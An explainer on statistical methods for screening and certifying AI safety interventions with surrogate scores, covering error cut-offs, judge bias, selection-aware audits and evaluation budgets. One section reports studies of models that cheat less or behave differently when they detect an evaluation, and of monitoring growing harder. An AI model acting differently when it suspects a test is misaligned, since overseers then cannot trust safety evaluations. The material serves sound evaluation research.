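The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the measured offline effects, 0.465 / 5 = 0.093. True online effects vary around the predicted values with a variance of 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.0468, or a standard deviation of 0.216.

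Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. To release a change without an A/B test, it needs a predicted effect at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.356 points. To reject a change, it needs a predicted effect at least that far below zero. Solving for x gives

accept if x ≥ 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 3.79

drop if x ≤ 0.5 − (0.356 + 0.05) / 0.093 = −3.87

Schultzberg gives the same upper cut-off and reports that the rule accepts 7.1% of interventions and drops 2.5%. The paper doesn't give the lower cut-off for a 5% limit, but a cut-off of −3.87 reproduces the 2.5%.

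The other 90% of interventions need a full test, even though the offline test is fairly good. Even with a squared correlation of 0.9, the rule would send more than two thirds of them to testing. If the safety team's surrogate were as good as the offline test in the example, the rule would accept about 21 of the 300 candidates, drop 8 and test 271. The team can test only 20, so about 250 candidates would go untested even though the evidence does not rule them out. The team should record these as untested, not as failures, and reconsider them when it has more data or a larger budget.

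A safety team will usually want a candidate to reach a pass mark, not just beat the unchanged model. Suppose the pass mark is 0.85, candidates with a given score have that value on average, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. With a 5% limit, the team could accept candidates that score above 0.93 and drop those below 0.77. It could also set different limits, such as 1% for accepting and 10% for dropping. If an intervention will protect a deployed model, the team has little reason to accept it on its score alone, because it can evaluate the few candidates it might deploy. Accepting on the score is more useful for intermediate choices, such as which version of a filter to develop further.

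The team doesn't need to know how noisy the surrogate scores are, because the slope uses the variance of the scores as measured. The team does have to use held-out predictions for the past tests, so that the old scores are about as inaccurate as the new ones. It also has to subtract the noise in the full evaluations.

The cut-offs are estimates, so the share of accepted changes that have no benefit or do harm can exceed the chosen limit. In simulations with 100 past interventions and a 5% limit, this share averaged 3.3% but exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulated histories. With 200 past interventions, it exceeded 5% in 13% of them.

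### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline changes from the archive of Upworthy, a media site that showed different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

After correction for noise, the squared correlation between the rating effects and the click effects was only 0.023. Noise was not the main problem, since about 93% of the variance in the rating effects and 74% of the variance in the click effects was real. With a 10% error limit, the rule required a gain of 134 points to accept a headline, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. It also dropped no headlines, so all 183 went to full testing.

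The weak relationship is unsurprising, because a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. The result provides little evidence about offline tests that measure something closer to the outcome. It does show an advantage of cut-offs, since ranking the headlines by rating would have produced a top twenty no matter how uninformative the ratings were.

### Which past tests belong together

The method assumes that past and new interventions come from the same class. Mixing classes can make a proxy look accurate even if it can't rank interventions within a class. Suppose system-prompt changes have an average effect of −3 on both the proxy and the target measure, and new training methods have an average effect of +3 on both. Within each class, the two effects are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, the pooled data have a covariance of 9 and variances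 of 10, so the squared correlation is 81/100 = 0.81. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the classes, so the proxy can't be used to pick out the better prompt changes.

Schultzberg therefore advises defining the classes before looking at the relationship. This is hard with 150 past tests, since six types of intervention would leave 25 for each. A hidden subgroup causes a similar problem. In one simulation, a fifth of the interventions had a weaker link between the two measures, and 26% of the accepted changes were mistakes, despite a 10% limit.

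The history may also contain only interventions that looked promising. This narrows the range of screening scores, so subtracting the full noise variance can remove too much. In one example with a true squared correlation of 0.6, keeping only the interventions with above-average screening scores raises the corrected figure to about 2.4. A squared correlation can't exceed 1, so the standard repair sets it to 1, which falsely indicates a perfect relationship. The team can correct for the old screening rule if it knows what the rule was, so it should record how it chose the tests in each round.

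### When the judge is less accurate for treated outputs

A language model often judges the responses in both screening and full evaluations. If its error rates are the same for the treated and untreated systems, the measured effects shrink but keep their direction, whereas unequal error rates can reverse a measured effect.

In Schultzberg's example, the judge passes 90% of good responses and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. The untreated system gives good responses 63% of the time, and the treated system 65%. But the treated system writes in a different style, and the judge passes only 87% of its good responses. The measured pass rates are

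untreated: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

treated: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding more prompts would only make the wrong answer more precise.

For safety, the opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an intervention leaves the share of safe responses at 63% but makes the harmful ones harder to recognise, so that the judge wrongly passes 15% of them instead of 5%. The measured pass rate rises by 3.7 points to 62.25%, even though the share of safe responses hasn't changed. The team can detect this by having people grade a sample of responses from both systems and comparing the judge's error rates on the two sets.

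### When the full evaluation mispredicts behaviour in use

A full evaluation is also a stand-in for how the model behaves in use, which is what the team cares about. The ranking is still right if tests overstate every candidate's safety by the same amount, but it may be wrong if some interventions change how a model responds to being tested.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for risks including sabotage. In one set of these tests, AISI could not rule out that models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated. Monitoring models in use may not catch what the tests miss, because several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

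One small experiment shows how this could affect a comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat. Version 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates fell to 53% and 7%. The added line doubled the newer version's advantage from 23 to 46 points. These results are tentative and come from a single task.

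Safety evaluations can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

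A safety team therefore needs to know how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often the model suspects one. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that this suspicion had shaped one of the model's choices. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. A safety team can evaluate its leading candidates with and without cues that suggest a test, and treat the ranking as doubtful if it changes. It can also record each deployed intervention's effect both in the full evaluation and in deployment, which over time would build the history that Schultzberg's method needs.

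### Many acceptable strategies in St. Louis

A team can also use a surrogate to list every candidate that seems good enough, instead of looking for a single best one. In *Start from the End*, O'Gara, Kasman and colleagues (2025) did this for the Omicron wave of COVID-19 in St. Louis. Their agent-based model simulates 2.6 million people over 60 days. They varied ten policies, including testing, vaccination, contact tracing and masks, and ran each of 1,500 configurations twenty times, for a total of 30,000 runs.

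Their surrogate combines boosted trees, which predict the average number of infections, with a Gaussian process, which models the trees' remaining errors and estimates uncertainty. The goal was at most 500,000 infections, compared with about 842,000 under the policies in place. The researchers scored 500,000 combinations of the ten policies. They also looked at combinations that kept contact tracing and mask adherence in the lower half of their ranges, and the surrogate predicted that 71% of those would meet the goal.

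With so many acceptable options, policymakers can choose by other criteria. The researchers looked for the mildest combinations, measured by the sum of the squares of the ten policy intensities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two policies at half strength score 0.5 and one at full strength scores 1, so this measure favours combinations of mild policies. They ran the ten mildest acceptable combinations through the simulator. One cut the variation in infection rates between more and less vulnerable neighbourhoods by more than half.

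In some of the ten cases, the simulator produced more infections than the surrogate had predicted. O'Gara and colleagues note that the mildest policies are the hardest test, since they are most likely to miss the goal. Picking policies that only just pass also favours those whose infections the surrogate underestimates. The paper shows 90% prediction intervals for many of its results but describes the filter only in terms of estimated infections. Requiring the interval's upper end to be below 500,000 would have been safer, though it would have excluded some policies that work.

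The researchers did not choose the ten runs at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how many of the other acceptable policies would really meet the goal. They also did not re-simulate any of the combinations the surrogate rejected in this search, so it is unknown how many it rejected wrongly.

### Choosing the shortlist

The right size for a shortlist depends on how accurate the surrogate is. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that the best of 300 candidates is on the shortlist is then roughly:

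| Candidates advanced | Chance of including the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 40 | 89% |

If the full evaluations are exact, advancing twenty candidates instead of one reduces the average regret from about 4.2 points to about 0.5. Advancing more than twenty reduces it only slightly further. If the surrogate's errors are twice as large, a shortlist of twenty includes the best candidate only about 40% of the time, and reaching 75% would take about 75 candidates.

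The team can estimate how long its shortlist should be by splitting its 150 past tests into five groups of 30, as in the earlier check of regret, and noting where the surrogate ranks the test with the best measured result in each group. If that test is usually in the top three but sometimes tenth, a shortlist of 20 out of 300 will miss some excellent candidates.

Twenty near-copies are much less useful than twenty different candidates, because the surrogate will probably make the same error on every copy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it badly overrates any given type of intervention. That is also the chance that every candidate does much worse than predicted if the whole shortlist is of one type. With ten candidates from each of two types, and independent errors, the chance falls to 9%. A simple rule is to go down the ranking, skip any candidate that closely resembles one already chosen,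 and take at most five of each type. Where a forest gives many candidates the same score, the team should spread its choices across the tied group. In the earlier steering example, it would test strengths near both edges and in the middle of the top leaf.

The team should also fully evaluate two or three candidates chosen at random from the whole dropped group, not just the near misses, because a type of candidate that the surrogate seriously underrates could be anywhere in the ranking. Checking three will probably reveal a common failure but could easily miss a rare one. If half of the dropped candidates deserved a place on the shortlist, the chance of finding at least one is 88%. If 5% did, the chance is 14%, rising to about 66% after seven rounds of three.

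Schultzberg simulated a similar safeguard for changes accepted without a test. In the simulation, large offline gains no longer led to better outcomes from the seventh round on. The company still accepted about 19 of 150 changes per round, and 31% of those were mistakes, although the limit was 10%. The changes that still went to full testing had smaller offline gains, and monitoring their results exposed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Testing a random 40% of the accepted changes exposed it in 96%, typically within three or four rounds.

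## Confirming the winners and dividing the budget

A surrogate's scores can decide which candidate the team tests next, but only full evaluations should decide which candidate is best, how safe it is, or when to stop searching. Ma and Zhao call this the separation principle. The team can use the surrogate however it likes during the search, even refitting the surrogate on its own predictions. A bad surrogate will waste evaluations, but it can't make the team's conclusions wrong if they are calculated from measured results alone.

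Some simulation searches already work this way. Habtemariam and Lee used a surrogate to rank configurations in every round, but chose the one with the best simulator result as the final answer. They note that searches guided only by a surrogate tend to settle on false optima.

### Why measured results are enough

The proof puts a margin of error around each candidate's average measured value. After k evaluations of a candidate, the margin is

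σ √( (2/k) × ln( π²Nk² / 3δ ) )

where σ is the standard deviation between evaluations of one candidate, N is the number of candidates and δ is the chance of error the team accepts. The team may drop a candidate only when the top of its range is below the bottom of another candidate's range. It may declare a winner only when the bottom of the winner's range is above the top of every other range.

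If every range contains its candidate's true value, the team never drops the best candidate under these rules. The top of that candidate's range is at least its true value, and no other candidate's range can start above that value.

The guarantee on the ranges holds even though the surrogate chooses which candidates to evaluate. To see why, imagine a list, written in advance, of the random error in every evaluation the team could run. The surrogate affects which entries the team reads, but not what they contain. The formula makes the ranges wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of them misses at any point on the list.

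This protection makes the margins much wider. With 20 candidates, a σ of 0.05 and a δ of 5%, ten evaluations of each candidate give a margin of 0.077, compared with 0.031 for an ordinary 95% margin on one candidate. With a single evaluation of each, the margin is 0.19, so the winner would have to lead by more than 0.38 to be confirmed as the best. A team with twenty evaluations can therefore report how each tested candidate did, but it can rarely prove that its winner is the best of the twenty, let alone of all 300.

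### How a surrogate can confirm its own mistake

Ma and Zhao also show that counting predictions as measurements can make the wrong candidate win. Suppose candidate A has a true value of 0.60 and candidate B has 0.90, but the surrogate predicts 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B. If the team records these predictions as test results in every round, the averages stay at 0.90 and 0.60 while the margins shrink. With the same σ and δ, the margin is 0.156 after one round and 0.125 after two. The ranges no longer overlap after the second round, so A wins under the rule even though the team has run no full evaluations.

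This happens every time, because copies of one prediction agree with each other. A team could do it by accident if someone filled the gaps in a table with predictions and a colleague later averaged the columns. Marking every value as measured or predicted prevents that.

Predictions can still contribute to a conclusion if real measurements correct them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines labels from several language-model judges with human checks on randomly chosen items. The random checks make the result valid, and the judges affect only how many checks are needed. The method remained valid when the judges were biased, when they shared most of their errors, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items.

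A related approach gives each candidate a lower limit on its true value. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, adjusts these limits for the difference between past candidates and those the surrogate proposes. In a synthetic test with a target of 90%, the adjusted limits held 99% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a standard method without the adjustment. Ma and Zhao point out that the 90% target applies to a new candidate in general, not to one the team picked because its limit was high.

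### A claim of 0.43 and a result of 0.34

Ma and Zhao measured the rule's effect on choosing gradient-boosting settings. Each search began with 40 full evaluations and recommended the best setting evaluated so far. When a random forest proposed settings, the search reached the target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random selection.

They also tried a ridge regression trained only on the worse half of the settings. Its proposals were poor, and for most of the 340 evaluations the search did worse than picking settings at random. But the search always recommended a setting that had been measured, so the value it reported was never higher than the measured one.

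When they trusted the same surrogate without checking the setting it selected, the predicted value was 0.43 and the actual value was 0.34. That gap is 22% of the task's range of values, and the regret was 38% of the range. This surrogate was trained on deliberately biased data, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far off a typical surrogate would be. One full evaluation of the selected setting would have revealed the gap.

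### Auditing the selections

Evaluating every selection is the safest policy, but a team may want to reuse a surrogate many times and know how often its selections disappoint. An earlier section showed that tests on random candidates can't establish this at a reasonable cost. A *selection-aware audit* tests the selections themselves:

1. Fix the surrogate, the pool size and the method of generating candidates.
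2. Generate a new pool and let the surrogate select its highest-scoring candidate.
3. Fully evaluate that candidate and record whether it failed, for example by falling more than 0.05 below its score.
4. Repeat with new pools, then calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

If there are no failures in T rounds, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/T)

This gives 14% after 20 rounds and 1% after about 300. Failures raise the limit, so two in 120 rounds would give about 5%.

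The cost depends on what the team wants to guarantee. These are three of Ma and Zhao's guarantees, all at 95% confidence:

| Guarantee | Full evaluations |
|---|---|
| At most 20% of selections fall below a measured floor | 120 |
| At most 1% of selections are over-predicted by more than the tolerance | About 300, with no failures |
| At most 10% of selections are worse than the best in a pool of 100 by more than the tolerance | At least 5,990 |

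For the value guarantee in the first row, the team sorts the 120 measured values and takes the twelfth lowest as the floor. If more than 20% of selections really fell below that floor, the team would expect at least 24 of its 120 results there, but at most 11 can be below the twelfth lowest value. The team sets the floor from the measured values, not the surrogate's scores, so a weak surrogate results in a low floor. If the evaluations are noisy, lowering the floor by about 2.4 standard deviations of the noise keeps the share of selections below it to at most 25%.

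The ranking guarantee in the last row needs so many evaluations because the team can't identify the best candidate in a pool without evaluating the whole pool. It instead estimates the selection statistic from the earlier comparison of 432 surrogates, with two evaluations per round, and multiplies the statistic's upper limit by the pool size. For pools of 100 and a 10% limit, the statistic has to be below 0.1%. Showing that takes 2,995 rounds in which the new random candidate never beats the selected one by more than the tolerance. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can use far fewer evaluations in the worst case.

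This method is also conservative, because the selection statistic is above zero even for a perfect surrogate. On one artificial problem with several nearly equal peaks, the calculated limit stayed at about 73% even for a surrogate that predicted every true value exactly. A surrogate that does not qualify for the ranking guarantee may therefore still rank candidates well.

Which candidates are evaluated matters as much as whether there are 120 of them or some other number. In 16 comparisons, Ma and Zhao used 120 random candidates to set a floor that should fail for at most 20% of candidates. It failed for 12% to 23% of new random candidates, but for up to 99% of the candidates the surrogate selected. The audit's floor had the same 20% limit and failed for 4% to 15% of the selected candidates.

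### When to repeat the audit

An audit's guarantee covers only one fitted surrogate and one source of candidates. Refitting the surrogate cancels the guarantee, even if the only new data are the audit's own results, so the team has to choose between using those results to improve the surrogate and keeping the guarantee.

Ma and Zhao audited surrogates that choose neural-network architectures, then gradually added weak architectures to the candidate pools. The original floors still held when about a tenth of the candidates had changed. At about a fifth, the worst failure rate was 22%, just over the 20% limit, and at two fifths it was 27%. New audits restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. When they instead changed the images used to measure accuracy, the guarantee also held in all 24 new audits, and each used 120 evaluations, the same number as the original audit.

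*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports similar problems at companies that use measures to predict long-term results from short-term ones. Practitioners generally agreed that these measures work only within one class of experiments. Measures learned from old notification experiments can go out of date as the experiments change. For a safety team, a new base model, kind of attack or judge would be a reason to repeat the audit. A team that already follows Schultzberg's advice to test a random share of accepted changes can use the results to tell when a new audit is due.

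### When screening saves evaluations

Whether a surrogate reduces the cost of a certified result depends on what the team wants to certify.

If the team has a fixed set of unrelated candidates and wants to prove which is best, the surrogate can't reduce the number of candidates the team has to test. Any candidate without a full evaluation might be the best, and results for the others give no information about it. Ma and Zhao ran the full proof procedure on the 1,152 gradient-boosting settings with artificial noise added. Certifying a setting within 5% of the range took 480,555 evaluations on average, or about 417 per setting. Their search without a certificate used 340 evaluations in total.

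Screening helps when the team can generate new candidates freely and needs only some that pass a fixed threshold. If the threshold is the level reached by the top 1% of candidates, random testing takes about 100 full evaluations to find each success. On the architecture task, 25.3% of the candidates that the surrogate selected from pools of 100 passed this threshold, so each success took about four full evaluations, roughly 25 times fewer than with random testing.

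That figure leaves out the 200 evaluations used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. Including them gives:

| Good candidates wanted | Evaluations for each, with screening | Evaluations for each, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | 100 |
| 4 | 84 | 100 |
| 25 | 17 | 100 |
| 100 | 7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100 |

Finding 100 good candidates with the full procedure takes one-fourteenth of the budget that random testing needs, but finding just one takes three times as much as random testing. A smarter search without a surrogate would also do better than random testing, so a real team would probably save less than this.

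Most safety teams want one good intervention, but they also need fewer evaluations than this calculation assumes. A team with 150 past tests already has its training data. If it fully evaluates every candidate it selects, it learns directly whether each one passes, so it doesn't need the audit either. It then needs only about four evaluations for each success, or however many its own surrogate requires.

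### Guardrail menus and training recipes

Abdulkadir tested a fixed set of 48 guardrail settings. Proving which is best would require results for all 48 and far more prompts than the study used. If each setting had its own prompts, measuring a difference of two percentage points in malware success between two settings with the mild filter, with a 95% margin of error of two points, would take about 4,700 prompts per setting instead of 50.

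However, these 48 settings are related, since each combines four optional instructions with one of three filter modes. If each component had the same effect in every combination, seven well-chosen settings would determine the values of all 48 in noise-free tests: one as a baseline, four to measure the instructions and two to measure the other filter modes. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) studies searches of this kind, where the candidates' values follow a known structure. The result for fixed menus doesn't apply to such searches, and Ma and Zhao list the possible savings as their main open problem. But if two instructions interfere with each other, a proof that assumes their effects add up could certify the wrong setting.

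A search over training recipes is open-ended because the team can keep generating new combinations of data mixtures, training methods and learning rates. As an invented example, suppose that one in 50 of all recipes meets the team's safety bar, compared with one in five of those the surrogate selects. With twenty full evaluations, the chance of finding at least one recipe that meets the bar is 33% if the recipes are chosen at random and 99% if the surrogate selects them. The first few evaluations would show whether the real rates are nearly as good.

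The team can sometimes turn the first kind of problem into the second. If it needs only a guardrail that keeps attack success below a certain level, not the best of the 48, it can stop at the first one that clearly does.

### Where to spend evaluations on the surrogate

Before the final tests, a team may run some evaluations only to improve the surrogate. The obvious choice is to test the candidates the surrogate already ranks highest. Ma and Zhao compared this with other ways of choosing candidates, using artificial problems with 12,000 candidates where one broad region was best and three smaller peaks could mislead the search.

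On a version with eight inputs, six of them irrelevant, a forest needed 600 results to qualify for the ranking guarantee when trained on randomly chosen candidates and 1,800 when trained mostly on its own predicted winners. Some searches settled on one of the misleading peaks and kept testing there, so they yielded little information about the best region. Splitting each batch evenly between predicted winners and random candidates didn't help much. The audit took another 6,742 evaluations in each case, so training mostly on predicted winners raised the total number of evaluations by only 16%.

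A second experiment seems to show the opposite. The researchers started with perfect predictions and raised some by twice the tolerance, which broke the surrogate's ranking guarantee. They then replaced predictions with true values, doubling the batch size each time. When they corrected the highest predictions first, they restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting random predictions did not restore it in any case they tested, even after 6,400 corrections.

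The two surrogates made different errors. In the repair experiment, every wrong prediction was too high, so the harmful ones were near the top of the ranking and testing the top exposed them. A surrogate that is still learning also scores some good candidates too low. Those never reach the top, so a team that tests only its top candidates can't tell whether it is missing any. Only tests spread across the whole space will find them.

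The comparison also concerns a guarantee about the whole ranking, but a team that wants only one good candidate may do well by testing predicted winners, especially if the outcome changes smoothly. Papageorgiou and colleagues found that sampling a surrogate's peaks and valleys worked surprisingly well for smooth, noise-free functions of one input, and that sampling unexplored gaps as well worked even better. For safety interventions, it makes sense to spread the early tests widely and test the predicted winners in later rounds.

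### When noise matters more than the surrogate

This all assumes the tests are precise enough to guide the search. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, describe a case where they weren't. The task was to set stock levels for four products in a simulated warehouse. The warehouse's cost averaged 222, and chance shifted it by about 3.5 in a single simulation.

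Their search method changes each setting slightly and reruns the simulation to estimate which direction lowers the objective. It then takes a step in that direction and keeps the new settings only if the objective drops far enough. A neural network fitted to earlier runs can propose extra steps, but the method accepts them only if they pass a check in the simulation.

At first the search usually returned the settings it started with. Dividing a noisy difference in cost by a very small change in a setting magnified the noise, so the estimated slopes had errors of about 35 when the true slopes were around 1. With slopes this large, the method accepted a step only if it reduced the cost by about 1,250. Each time it failed, it tried a smaller change, which doubled the noise.

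Bian and Xie repaired the method with three changes, mainly by averaging ten simulation runs for each result. The repairs lowered the cost by a median of 10.40. Adding the neural network to the repaired method gave no further reduction (0.00). Across thirty search runs, the network made only 31 proposals, and in thirteen of those runs it made none because the search stopped before it had enough data. Going back to one simulation run per result raised the cost by 12.72, while undoing either of the other two changes made no detectable difference.

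On 117 noise-free problems, the same kind of network had raised the number solved from 67 to 84, so the network itself could be useful. Bian and Xie also point out that experienced simulation researchers wouldn't estimate slopes from single runs. A safety team that scores 300 candidates with a surrogate fitted to 150 past tests doesn't depend on a search that can stall like this, but it still has to compare noisy results. If its leading candidates differ by less than the noise, extra seeds and prompts will help more than a better surrogate.

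### What an audit would cost a safety team

Ma and Zhao tested on training settings, network architectures and artificial functions, for which they could look up every true value, but a safety team has to pay to measure each one. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass of a software-engineering benchmark for AI agents costs a few hundred dollars, and many practitioners can't afford dozens of passes. One pass through the 500 tasks in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents can find security flaws in code, would cost over $600 with Claude Opus 4.8, or $1,658 if the model could start additional agents.

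At those prices, the 120 evaluations for a value guarantee would cost between $72,000 and $199,000, and the 5,990 for a ranking guarantee would cost between $3.6 million and $9.9 million. Training the candidates would cost extra. For a small model on the team's own hardware, the same benchmark cost $0.82 per pass, so 120 passes would cost about $100. Full audits are therefore realistic for research on small models, but not for most teams working with large ones.

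### What a team can do with twenty evaluations

A team with twenty full evaluations should keep some of them for retests. The highest of many measured results is usually too high, for the same reason that the highest surrogate score is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this with language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models chose between versions using 16 test items, the final version's score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

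One reasonable plan is to test fifteen shortlisted candidates and two chosen at random from those the surrogate ranked too low for the shortlist, then use the last three evaluations to retest the leaders on new prompts. Cutting the shortlist from twenty to fifteen lowers the chance of including the best candidate by only a few percentage points, if the surrogate is as accurate as in the earlier example. New prompts are enough if the team plans to deploy the exact model it tested, but if it will train the model again, it should also retrain the leaders with new seeds.

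The team should report only the new results for the finalists. The winner's new result has no selection bias if the team names the winner before the retest, but a small bias remains if it picks the best of the three new results. With 600 prompts and about 90% of attacks failing, that bias would be about one percentage point if the three were equally good.

Guardrails and other interventions that need no training allow a more flexible plan. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) describes *sequential halving*, which tests all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half and repeats with more tests for each survivor. Twenty evaluations of 600 prompts use 12,000 in total. Divided equally over four rounds, these would give 16 candidates about 187 prompts each, then eight candidates 375, four candidates 750 and the last two 1,500. The final comparison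 would be more precise than with 600 prompts, as long as each round uses new prompts.

If the team will reuse the surrogate on new pools, it can also run a small audit by fully evaluating the selection from each of 14 new pools and using the lowest result as a floor. If more than 20% of selections fell below that floor, the chance of seeing none among 14 would be under 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that at least 80% of future selections will reach it. This standard calculation assumes exact measurements, and the floor will often be lower than one from 120 evaluations. The audit would also use most of the budget, so it makes sense only if the team expects to use later selections without testing each one.

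The retest may not separate the finalists. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting for selection reduced inflation in language-model leaderboard scores, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank. If two finalists' scores on new prompts differ by less than the margin of error, the team can report a tie and choose the one that refuses fewer harmless requests or costs less to run.
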